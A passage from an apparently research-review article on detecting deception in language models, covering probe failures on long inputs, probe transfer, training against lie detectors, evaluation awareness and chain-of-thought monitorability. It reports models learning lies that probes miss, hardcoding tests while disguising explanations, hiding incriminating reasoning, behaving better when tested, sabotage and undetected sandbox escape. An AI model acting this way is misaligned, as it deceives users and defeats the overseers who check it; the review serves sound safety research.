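| Highest average over ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The first probe fails because averaging dilutes the signal, just as it hides a short lie in a long report. A request of 100 tokens among 900,000 makes up one nine-thousandth of the average. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but this didn't help enough until the training data included long examples, which made training 22 times as expensive.

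Taking the single highest score avoids dilution but makes false alarms more likely as prompts get longer. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, independently of the others, a 1,000-token prompt has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and a 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance. One of Kramár and colleagues' designs that relied on highest scores caught every long attack but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. As a compromise, the probe in the last row computes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It worked on long prompts without having trained on any.

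The failures in the first two rows could be partly due to thresholds, which Kramár and colleagues set on short prompts. Neither probe flagged many harmless long prompts, so lower thresholds for long inputs might have caught more attacks. Detectors that read text can also do worse on long inputs. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, used as a judge, missed 11% of short attacks and 55% of long ones, although the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better on long attacks than on short ones.

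Changing the input's language may do less damage. In *Rift*, a probe trained only on lies in English also separated lies from honest answers in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German, with an AUROC of 1.000 even when the prompts were matched for length. A perfect score may mean the test was easy. The results on long prompts are more worrying for a deception detector, because agents can produce very long records.

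### Moving to an unrelated model

Unlike a model trained from scratch, an updated model starts from the old model's weights, so much of its internal organisation carries over. As Tsatsos notes, MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2024 that directions for detecting deliberately backdoored models worked across models built on the same base but not across different bases. In Dingeto's experiments, probes moved from one model to another failed completely even when the models differed only in their random starting point. Fitting a map between the two models made the probes work again in all six of those cases, but the models had the same design and were trained on the same very simple data.

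Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid the need for matching activations by describing each input by its similarity to a fixed set of examples. For an input with activations *u* and an example with activations *v*, they compute the angle

*s*(*u*, *v*) = arccos(*u*·*v* / (|*u*||*v*|)).

With 300 examples, every input becomes a list of 300 angles, whatever the model's size. A probe trained on these lists from one model can also work on lists from another.

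On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of their advantage over guessing. AUROC for identifying the correct answer barely changed on general knowledge questions, from 0.962 to 0.959. But it fell from 0.891 to 0.725 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of popular misconceptions, which suggests that transferred probes may have trouble detecting convincing lies. Probes trained on the new models could still identify the correct answers on TruthfulQA, so the information was present in a form that the transferred probes couldn't use.

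Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, used 600 unlabelled sentences to fit a rotation between two models' activations, so that a probe trained on one model could be used on the other. They tested six models from four families, with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Probes for properties of the prompt, such as whether a request was unsafe, kept 94% to 99.5% of their advantage over guessing after transfer. More flexible maps matched the 600 sentences better but transferred the probes less well. Ordinary sentences vary little along some directions, and a flexible map shrinks those directions to reduce its overall error, even though a probe may need them.

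Transfer worked much less well when the label depended on what the new model did. Alpman and Altun tested probes that predict whether a model will change its answer to agree with the user. After transfer, AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.62 for a logistic probe and from 0.78 to 0.71 for a probe based on the difference between group averages. This was partly because the models gave in to users on different questions, so a label that was right for one model could be wrong for another.

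Labels for deception may not carry over between models either, because they can depend on what each model believes. The most direct evidence on transferring deception probes is mixed. In *Rift*, a probe built on a Qwen model also detected deception in Phi-3 and SmolLM2 after the researchers rescaled each model's features, but results across model families became inconsistent after controlling for prompt length.

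Alpman and Altun recommend training a new probe when the original texts are available and using transfer when they aren't. For deception, the developer must also check that the old labels still apply, because denying a hidden goal is a lie only if the new model has that goal and knows it does.

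## What happens when a model is trained against its detector?

A developer can run a detector on a finished model and discard the model if it is flagged, or include the detector's score in training so that the model earns less reward for responses that look deceptive. Unlike ordinary updates, both methods favor models that pass the detector, but they have very different effects on what a passing score means.

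### Rejecting finished models

Suppose a detector misses 10% of deceptive models and wrongly rejects 1% of honest ones. If 200 of 1,000 candidate models are deceptive, 20 of those pass, along with 792 of the 800 honest ones, so about 2.5% of the models that pass are deceptive. In general, if *π* is the share of candidates that are deceptive, *m* the share of deceptive models the detector misses and *f* the share of honest models it rejects, Bayes' rule gives

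share of passing models that are deceptive = *πm* / (*πm* + (1 − *π*)(1 − *f*)).

The result depends heavily on *π*. If 99% of the candidates are deceptive, about 91% of those that pass are deceptive too, and the developer has to train about nine models to find one that passes.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post from 2025, argues that this calculation doesn't apply when the detector is part of the training. Suppose every deceptive model that fails has a counterpart with nearly the same weights that is just as deceptive but passes. Penalizing failure will then probably just turn the first model into the second. Nearly all the deceptive models pass, so they still make up about 20% of the total instead of 2.5%. The post compares two people looking for a French speaker. One asks strangers in the street to translate a sentence, and the first who can do it probably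 speaks French. The other advertises a large prize for a translation, and people who speak no French look it up.

Even for finished models, the calculation assumes that the candidates are independent. A commenter on the post notes that most of a developer's ideas for training honest models may work, or almost none may. In an extreme case, there is a 20% chance that all the candidates are deceptive and an 80% chance that none are. If the first candidate passes, the chance that it is deceptive is still 2.5%. But if the first fails and the second passes, the chance that the second is deceptive is 69%, because the first would rarely have failed if it were honest. A developer who keeps training candidates until one passes will release a deceptive model 20% of the time. A rejection is therefore evidence against the next candidate too, unless the developer changes how they train it.

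### Lie detectors in preference training

Companies often train models on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. If a convincing lie fools the judges, this training rewards lying. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested a remedy in which a detector checks the answers first and sends any it flags to a more careful, expensive reviewer. They used their DolusChat dataset of about 65,000 pairs of truthful and deceptive answers. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened.

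Cundy and Gleave trained a linear probe on 5% of the examples and simulated the judges on the rest. A truthful answer was worth 1 point, a lie that the probe missed 2 points and a lie that it caught −1. The simulated judge preferred the truthful answer with probability

*P* = e^(*R*ₜ) / (e^(*R*ₜ) + e^(*R*_d)),

where *R*ₜ and *R*_d are the points for the truthful and deceptive answers. The judge therefore chose a missed lie over the truth about 73% of the time, and usually chose the truth over a caught lie.

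They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on these judgements using either GRPO or DPO. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question, a reward model trained on the judgements scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. DPO is an offline method, meaning the model learns directly from the stored pairs of answers instead of writing its own.

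Models trained with GRPO lied in more than 85% of their answers when the probe's true positive rate was below about 75%. Models trained with DPO lied in fewer than 25% of their answers at realistic detection rates.

The GRPO models learned to tell the kinds of lies the probe missed. If the probe catches a share *t* of lies, an average lie earns 2(1 − *t*) − *t* = 2 − 3*t* points, which is more than the 1 point for the truth only if *t* is below a third. Yet these models lied most of the time even when the probe caught about 70% of the lies in the dataset, so they were not lying at random. Cundy and Gleave confirm that they nearly always evaded the probe used in their training. A model trained with DPO never finds out how its own lies would score, so it has little opportunity to learn which ones the probe misses. The DPO models mostly learned how often the judges had preferred lies in general.

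Besides the probe's accuracy and the model's freedom to try out answers, a third factor decided whether training led to honesty or evasion. GRPO maximises

*J* = *R* − *β* · *D*,

where *R* is the reward and *D* is the relative entropy between the trained model's answers and those of the model it started from. A higher *β* keeps the model closer to its starting point, which in this case was fairly honest. When the probe caught about 70% of lies and *β* was below 0.05, about 90% of answers were undetected lies, but deception fell towards zero as *β* rose. When the probe caught about 90%, *β* mattered much less. At the lowest *β*, every answer began with the same stilted formula about responding with caution, which shows how far the model had moved to get past the probe.

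Some of these lies would still have been detectable. One GRPO model, trained with a probe that caught 57% of lies, lied in 93% of its answers. Nearly all of its answers scored below the threshold, but many scored well above honest ones. A lower threshold would have caught many of the lies, but it would also have raised more false alarms.

### Larger models and mismatched data

Larger models could make this method work better or worse. Their activations separate lies from truths more clearly, which helps the detector. But a larger reward model can learn more precisely which lies the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave found that a more powerful reward model generally led to more deception.

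*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* tested this on Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion. With the detector set to catch 99% of the lies in the training data, the share of responses that were undetected lies fell from 34% in the smallest Llama model to 14% in the largest. Undetected lies were also less common in larger Qwen models, although the trends were noisier when the detector caught fewer lies.

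Although 14% is an improvement, it is high for a detector with a true positive rate of 99%. If the detector had caught 99% of the trained models' own lies, undetected lies could have made up at most 1% of their responses. The largest model's lies must therefore have been much harder to detect than those in the training data, so a detector's accuracy before training is a poor guide to its accuracy afterwards.

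The detector also needs training data that resembles the data used to train the model. At a true positive rate of 90%, a detector trained on DolusChat flagged 0.3% of truthful DolusChat answers from Llama 70B and 1.9% from Qwen 32B. Detectors trained on two other datasets missed no more lies but flagged 3.7% to 14% of truthful answers for Llama and 43% to 67% for Qwen. Since every flagged answer goes to an expensive reviewer, the method would save little money at those rates. A cheaper version, which rejects flagged answers without review, worked about as well when false alarms were rare, but with frequent false alarms it would penalize the model for truthful answers.

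The source of the detector's training text also mattered. When researchers trained the detector on other models' answers and applied it to Llama 8B's own, it flagged more than half of the truthful answers when set to catch a large share of the lies. A developer using a detector in this way should train it on the model's own lies and truthful answers, which are the hardest examples to collect and label, as discussed in earlier sections.

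### Probe penalties on coding tasks

DolusChat is somewhat artificial. Every lie in it contradicts something in the conversation, so a monitor that reads the text can catch it. Preference learning is also a shrinking part of training, as developers now make more use of tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that passes tests.

Taufeeque and colleagues studied this kind of training in *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026). *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a literature review published in July 2026, describes their setup. A model writes a Python function and can see the test that will score it. It can write a general solution or "hardcode" the answer, for instance by writing a function that always returns 7 because the test expects 7. A penalty on long answers makes hardcoding earn more reward. The researchers then subtracted a penalty from the reward based on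 a deception probe's score.

Some models became honest, while others kept hardcoding but changed their explanations so that the probe's score fell. They might present the hardcoding as a sensible engineering decision. In other cases the model put the hardcoded answer where it would be graded but admitted that it was a hack. The user isn't deceived in those cases, so a low score may be correct even though the model still cheated.

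According to the review, strengthening either the probe penalty or the penalty for moving away from the original model made honesty more likely. When both penalties were strong enough, honest models passed as many tests as models that had never had an incentive to cheat. This held for all four models in the study.

The probe can discourage deception in this kind of training without directly pushing the model to disguise its activations. Training changes the model's weights in the direction

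average of *A*(*y*) · ∇ log *P*(*y*),

where *P*(*y*) is the probability that the model writes response *y*, ∇ log *P*(*y*) is the change in the weights that would make the response more likely, and *A*(*y*) is how much better its reward is than the average for that prompt. The probe's score affects only *A*(*y*), which is a single number. Training therefore makes low-scoring responses more likely, but it doesn't teach the model to write the same response with different activations.

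Activations can still change as a side effect of training. In the same coding tasks without a probe penalty, the AUROC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, and adding the penalty didn't increase this drift. A new probe trained to recognise hardcoding still had an AUROC of 1.00.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a probe can rank the truth backwards, scoring below 0.5, while the truth is still in the model's activations, so a score that low isn't necessarily evidence that the model is hiding it. Jayabahu rewarded Gemma 2 9B for telling an ally a secret number, 0 or 1, and telling a rival the opposite. A probe trained only on conversations with the ally had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with the rival. With the ally, the true number and the number the model was rewarded for saying were always the same, so the probe could have learned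 either. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000. This was an easy case, because the second probe had more training examples and the prompt stated the number outright.

### What a low score means after training

In *Fixed or just hidden?*, Hochberg (2026) reanalysed results that Taufeeque and colleagues had released. Every model in these runs could see one test but not the others, so Hochberg measured the gap between the share of solutions that passed the visible test and the share that passed every test. Taufeeque and colleagues treat a gap of more than 30 percentage points as a sign of a deceptive model.

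| Strength of probe penalty | Training runs | Runs with a gap above 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 21 (72%) |
| 1 | 86 | 46 (53%) |
| 3 | 90 | 31 (34%) |
| 10 | 90 | 13 (14%) |

There was much less cheating when the penalty was stronger. This is good evidence that training on a probe can improve behaviour, and it supports the review's account of the study.

However, a low probe score after this training was weak evidence that a particular model was honest. Hochberg kept only models whose responses scored 0.1 or less, both on the trained model's own activations and on the original model's activations when it read the same text. Of the 67 models that passed both checks, 19 (28%) still had a gap above 30 points, compared with 34% of all 266 models trained with a penalty. Rejecting the models that failed the checks therefore reduced this share only slightly, much as we would expect from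 the argument about training on a test.

The cut-off of 0.1 was only an illustration, and it was a poor fit for some probes. For two of the three sets of probe training data, it also excluded the models that had stayed closest to the original, all of which had small gaps. A cut-off chosen separately for each probe might have done better. A large gap doesn't prove a model cheated deliberately. Still, no cut-off can fix a reversed ranking, and the review reports that models with evasive explanations often ended training with lower probe scores than honest ones.

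### When concealment pays

The outcome also depends on whether the model can earn a good reward honestly. Hochberg works this out in a simple mathematical model in which a successful response earns 1 and the developer withholds that reward from any cheating the monitor detects. Let *d*_O be the chance of detecting open cheating and *d*_K the smaller chance of detecting concealed cheating. If cheating costs *k* in effort and concealing it costs a further *c*, the expected rewards are

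open cheating: 1 − *d*_O − *k*,

concealed cheating: 1 − *d*_K − *k* − *c*.

Concealed cheating therefore earns more than open cheating whenever *d*_O − *d*_K is greater than *c*. For example, suppose the monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 30% of concealed cheating, and *k* and *c* are both 0.05. Open cheating then earns 0.05 and concealed cheating 0.60. If effort reduces the payoff of a successful honest solution by 0.20, honest work earns 0.80 on a task the model is sure it can solve, so the penalty leads to honesty. On a task with only a 50% chance of an honest solution, honest work earns 0.40, less than concealed cheating. With these numbers, the model works honestly only if it is more than 75% confident that it can solve the task.

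The developer could reward the model for reporting that it can't solve a task, but in this example the reward would have to exceed 0.60, and the developer would also have to check for false reports. Hochberg's other remedy is to remove the reward for cheating, for instance by adding hidden tests that a hardcoded answer fails, so that the model gains nothing from concealment. Nobody has tested these payoff conditions on language models, but they fit the coding results, where the honest solution was always available and strong penalties produced honesty.

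A detector's accuracy matters less if honesty is easy to learn. The July review describes another set of coding experiments, in which a penalty from a probe that was only about 80% accurate eliminated cheating in every run, although a minority of runs showed signs of evasion. The penalty worked better than one from a 90% accurate monitor, possibly because the probe picked up early signs of cheating. Researchers have also deliberately trained models to defeat probes, and some kinds of probe withstood this much better than others.

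### Frozen and updated probes

Another option is to update the probe as the model changes. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, a study from September 2026, compared this with training against a frozen probe. Unlike in the coding experiments, the training worked backwards through the probe itself, so it pushed directly on the activations. For each token of a response, the loss was

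max(0, 1 + *z*),

where *z* is the probe's score and a positive *z* means "dishonest". The loss is zero once the score is −1 or lower. A second term kept the model close to its original behaviour on ordinary requests.

In tests on a different unwanted behaviour, the loss from a frozen probe fell to zero while the behaviour continued. The scores of good and bad responses had both fallen, which moved the bad ones across the probe's fixed boundary. The two groups were still easy to tell apart, as after the leftward shift in the example with two activations. When the researchers instead updated the probe after each training step, its direction turned by up to about 90 degrees as the model changed, and the behaviour improved.

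The researchers also used updated probes to train a reasoning model, Qwen3-14B, to be more honest. The probes learned from examples of models prompted to lie. The researchers measured honesty on 100 prompts from the MASK benchmark, which pressures models to contradict their own beliefs. The honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of 16, any of which could flag a response. Performance on general knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following stayed about the same. In one example, the original model invented evidence that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, while a trained model challenged the premise.

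These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the most honest version of each model using the same benchmark. With only 100 prompts, the difference between 0.63 and 0.75 could be partly due to chance. But the overall improvement is large, and it appeared on a different kind of lie from the one in the probes' training data.

Even after the model was trained against a probe, a fresh probe still separated honest from dishonest examples with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 for the original model. However, this test used labelled responses from the same dataset as the training, so it doesn't show whether a probe could detect the lies that the trained model still told. On MASK, fresh probes scored only 0.69 to 0.72, but the score before training was already low, at 0.73.

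In *Features as Rewards*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes another way to stop a model from changing its activations to get a better score from a probe. It used probes to reward Gemma 3 12B for correcting or withdrawing false claims. The probes read the responses through a frozen copy of the original model, so changing the trained model's activations couldn't improve its reward. False claims fell by 58% when the probes also monitored the finished model and prompted it to correct itself. Only about 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the model making fewer false claims to begin with. The probes worked equally well on the trained model's own activations, but most false claims of this kind are mistakes, and a model has less to gain from hiding a mistake than a lie.

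### The debate over training on interpretability

Many AI safety researchers think developers should never train on signals from a model's internals. Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's version of the argument from 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Training against a detector of bad thoughts produces some better thoughts and some bad thoughts that are harder to detect. In 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz called such training "the most forbidden technique", because it quickly destroys the tool developers need to tell whether a model is misbehaving. HUGO undermined steganalysis in a similar way, by hiding messages with almost no change to the features the detector used.

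Byrnes agrees that the argument holds for language models, but makes an exception for a possible brain-like system that stores beliefs and desires separately. If the reward changes only the desires, training cannot directly disguise the beliefs that the detector reads, though it could still do so indirectly.

The strongest argument against training on a model's activations is that developers then have nothing further to inspect if the bad behaviour seems to disappear. A developer who trains on behaviour can still inspect the model's written reasoning, and one who trains on the reasoning can still inspect the activations.

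Nanda (2026), in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, replies that all training rewards an imperfect measure of what developers want, and that it isn't obvious why developers may train on measures of behaviour but not on measures of internals. He also argues that training against one kind of detector need not ruin the others. If linear probes stop working, nonlinear probes or activation oracles might still work. He did not yet trust any lie detector enough to rely on it for audits, so there may be less to lose than critics assume.

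The July review similarly accepts training on some measures, as long as others with different weaknesses are kept out of training and reserved for checking. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* adds that ordinary training objectives already include many rough measures of alignment, so developers are always choosing which ones to train on and which to hold back.

This reply depends on the reserved detector failing in different cases from the one used in training. Hochberg notes that models trained against one probe have also evaded some probes that weren't part of the training. If two monitors treat open cheating and honest work alike, and the reserved monitor catches a larger share of concealed cheating, the difference between the shares of responses they flag is

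difference = (*d*′_K − *d*_K) · *κ*,

where *d*′_K is the reserved monitor's chance of detecting concealed cheating and *κ* is the share of responses that contain it. If the two monitors catch 60% and 30% of it, and the reserved one flags 6 percentage points more responses, then about 20% of responses contain concealed cheating. But if the model has learned to evade both equally well, the difference is zero however much it cheats.

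Researchers also disagree about which kind of training damages detectors most. According to the review, reinforcement learning is less worrying because it doesn't backpropagate through the probe. A commenter on Nanda's post suspects the opposite: reinforcement learning will teach a model habits that evade many probes, while backpropagating through one probe will mostly defeat that probe. In the coding experiments, the penalty added no drift in the activations, which supports the review, but models could still evade a probe by changing what they wrote.

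Nanda expects that a new probe would probably still work after a model is trained against a frozen one. He worries most about probes that developers keep updating, because each update closes off an easy way to evade the probe and so increases the pressure on the model to become unreadable. The September study found no such loss of readability for honesty, but its honesty training lasted only 30 steps.

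## Do behavioural tests and visible reasoning hold up better?

Behavioural tests and monitors of written reasoning don't use activations, so an update that only rotates a direction inside the network can't break them. But behavioural tests depend on how a model acts when someone is checking, and reasoning monitors depend on how much of its thinking the model writes down. Both can change as models become more capable.

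### Motive, opportunity and comparison

In MASK, the behavioural test that compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers to neutral questions, the pressure usually comes from a job the model has to do, such as writing a press statement. Ren and colleagues define

honesty score = 1 − *P*(lie),

where *P*(lie) is the share of scenarios in which the model lies. The contradiction between the two answers is not an artifact, because a model can't tell this kind of lie without it. Anyone who can send the model questions can look for it.

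*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure in MASK. Some scenarios concern well-known facts, and others give the model a private fact and encourage it to tell the user something else. The rest push it to stand by an earlier falsehood, make up statistics, continue a draft that contains false claims or write disinformation. Ren and colleagues found that lies were spread fairly evenly across the six. They list lie rates for ten models, all from early 2025 or before, ranging from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2.

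A model gets full credit for evasion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.4%, but none of the leading models was openly honest in more than 46% of scenarios, so Claude must have dodged the question, refused or shown no stable belief in at least 27%. A later model could raise its score by evading more often, without being any more truthful. The scoring is also somewhat noisy. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, they agreed with the automatic result on 86.4%.

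Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to know more facts (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest under pressure (−0.60). A detector that confused ignorance with lying would have shown honesty rising with computing power, so it was useful here to measure what a model believes separately from whether it is accurate.

MASK can still miss a lie in two ways. If a model gives the same false answer to the neutral questions as it does under pressure, the test counts it as honest. The model may also behave better in the test than it does with real users. Ren and colleagues tried to prevent this by avoiding placeholder names such as "ABC Company" and "John Doe", which can make a scenario look like a test. They also kept 500 of the scenarios private, to check whether models start doing suspiciously well on the public ones.

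### When a model recognises the test

Researchers call a model's recognition that it is in a test evaluation awareness. Suppose a model recognises a share *a* of the scenarios and lies in a share *r* of those, while it lies in a share *q* of the scenarios it takes for real. Then

measured lie rate = *ar* + (1 − *a*)*q*.

Suppose a model lies 40% of the time when it believes the situation is real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20% of the test scenarios, its measured lying rate is 32%. If a successor has the same habits but recognises 90%, the measured rate is 4%. The successor looks far more honest, but it has only become better at recognising tests.

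Behavioural tests are easier to interpret when a model misbehaves than when it behaves well. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether Anthropic's models would undermine AI safety research and found that Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as the earlier Opus 4.6. Such misbehaviour is concerning even if the model may have suspected a test, unless it was only playing along with an obvious fiction. Where newer models did well, AISI couldn't rule out that they had behaved differently because they knew it was a test.

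### Measuring evaluation awareness

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures awareness by asking a model whether a transcript comes from a test or from real use. It combines the answers over many transcripts and several wordings of the question. Of its 746 transcripts, 413 come from tests and 333 from real use. It collects new test transcripts from every model it evaluates, so that they reflect that model's own behaviour.

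Another way to check whether a model recognises a test is to read its activations. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), linear probes separated test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But the prompts also differ in format and subject, so a probe can separate them even if the model hasn't concluded that it is being tested.

Researchers disagree about how evaluation awareness changes with model size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported that it follows a power law, with the same pattern in four model families. Manek's *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) tested more sizes within each family, 11 models in all, and found no such universal law. In some families, awareness rose and fell with size,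 or declined. In Qwen and Gemma, the layer where a probe could best read awareness also moved, from late in the smaller models to early in the larger ones. Researchers who always probe at the same relative depth could therefore mistake this shift for a change in awareness.

The cues that models use to recognise a test may change too. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) studied models with fewer than 14 billion parameters and found that the larger ones relied less on the format of a prompt and more on its context. If this pattern holds, rewriting a multiple-choice question as ordinary prose might hide the test from a small model but not from a large one.

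The easiest measure is how often a model mentions testing in its reasoning, and the results vary widely. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), the rate stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of the episodes of one pre-release test, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). But a model can consider that possibility without concluding that it is being tested, and a pre-release safety test gives it more reason for suspicion than a question about preferences does. Low rates are also hard to interpret. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found very few mentions but says it is likely that models are sometimes aware of a test without mentioning it.

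### Does awareness change behaviour?

Researchers can test whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour by changing that awareness. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values bias their answers, then repeated the measurement with a note before every prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour. The note made nearly all the models mention testing more often and greatly reduced their bias. This is good evidence that models look better than they are when they know they are being tested, although the note may also act as a request to be careful.

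Other experiments try to reduce models' awareness that they are being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes one in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations until it behaved during tests as it did with real users. Because they trained the flaw into the model, the experiment shows that the adjustment can work, but not how many ordinary models need it. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* combined a similar adjustment with edits to the prompt. The combination changed the models' behaviour on about 71% of 200 prompts chosen because they made the models suspicious.

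Some evidence also points the other way. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities. A model may therefore remark that a scenario looks artificial and carry on as before. The parameter *a* in the formula matters only if *r* differs from *q*, and counting how often models mention being tested measures neither that difference nor its cause.

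Even so, models' awareness of being tested has already reduced the assurance developers can get from behavioural tests. One outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of an Anthropic model because the model mentioned testing so often that the results would have been unreliable. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals to deal with awareness that models don't reveal in their reasoning. Behavioural tests would then depend on the same activations that probes use.

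### Why models write down their reasoning

A language model performs a limited amount of computation for each token it produces, but it can get around this limit on long problems by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. If a task is too hard to do without these written steps, the model has to put some of its reasoning where a monitor can see it. Written reasoning is therefore close to necessary for long, difficult deceptions, though not for easy ones.

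When models do write out their reasoning, reading it helps monitors a great deal. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors of reasoning outperformed monitors of actions alone, and that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as a monitor, with its threshold set to allow 1.5% false positives. Astra caught 54% of sabotage when it saw only the agents' actions and 99% when it could also read their reasoning. GPT-5.5, an older model, caught 56% and 99%, so a better monitor did not make up for the missing reasoning.

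*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by a large group of researchers, recommended investing in this kind of monitoring but warned that the opportunity might be fragile. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report that many of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than they expected.

### How much models can do without writing

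To measure how much thinking a model can hide, researchers ask for an immediate answer and see how hard the problems can get. They rate each problem by the time *t* that a person would need, then fit a curve such as

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*s*),

where *p* is the model's success rate and *s* sets how quickly it falls as problems get longer. At *t* = *h* the success rate is 50%, so *h* is the model's time horizon without written reasoning.

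GPT-5.5's no-CoT time horizon was about 3 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably at 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks, which left too few hard problems to estimate its horizon precisely. Using only the 31 short-answer benchmarks gives an estimate of 2.5 hours. Adding ten imaginary benchmarks of long tasks, and assuming Astra would fail them all, reduces this to 19 minutes, and leaving out the benchmarks that no longer discriminate gives 9 minutes. Astra's success rate also falls gradually as problems get longer, so with a horizon of 19 minutes, it reaches 80% only on problems of about a minute and a half.

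The improvement doesn't depend on these assumptions. Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, and its accuracy on competition mathematics without written working was 77%, up from 39%. The team behind the estimate had forecast earlier in the year that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028. AISI's test used only mathematics. 凤凰网 reports that Astra solved problems in that test that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no earlier model had solved any that would take more than 6 minutes.

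This progress is partly a by-product of ordinary training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of a text, and developers track its success by its perplexity,

perplexity = e^(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one eighth would have a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with lower perplexity can do more without written reasoning, as can models with some changes to their architecture. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link with perplexity. Predicting the next line of a proof often means working out a step that nobody wrote down, which may be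 why the two go together.

The purpose of pretraining is to lower perplexity, so developers can't easily accept higher perplexity to keep models readable. Models can therefore become harder to monitor without anyone trying to defeat the monitors, unlike in steganography, where senders changed their methods to escape detection.

### Controlling what the reasoning reveals

A model that does write out its reasoning might leave out the incriminating parts. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at following instructions about what to include in their reasoning. Larger models were somewhat better at it, but more training after pretraining and longer thinking made models worse. But in November, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make models better at it.

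AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports growing control. According to 凤凰网's account, recent models are better at omitting something when researchers tell them to, though they still struggle to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures for how often models do this unprompted. The trend isn't smooth. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older Google model, had more control than any current one, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

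According to OpenAI's system card for Astra, quoted by the technology news site The Stack, the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did. It is often shorter and leaves out or weakens the evidence a monitor needs. Astra can also adjust its reasoning to make detection less likely when researchers tell it that a monitor is reading. However, OpenAI's agents still reasoned openly when they tried to tamper with their own records.

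If models stop showing their reasoning, monitors can only check their actions, and that is becoming less reliable too. AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a program can reach) while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64% of episodes in which the model refused, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all episodes. AISI tested a pre-release version without its usual safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

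### Training pressure on reasoning

Developers can also make written reasoning less useful for detecting deception by grading it during training. If a grader gives less reward when the reasoning mentions cheating, the model can get more reward by cheating less or by mentioning it less. Training can directly teach the model to mention it less because the model writes its reasoning token by token, and less revealing versions become more likely when they get more reward. A probe penalty in reinforcement learning doesn't directly teach the model to produce the same response with different activations.

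Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng quotes, describes a small training run with this kind of pressure. Signs of reward hacking, in which the model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, rose by 26% over the run, while words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible during training, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the decline in the first run.

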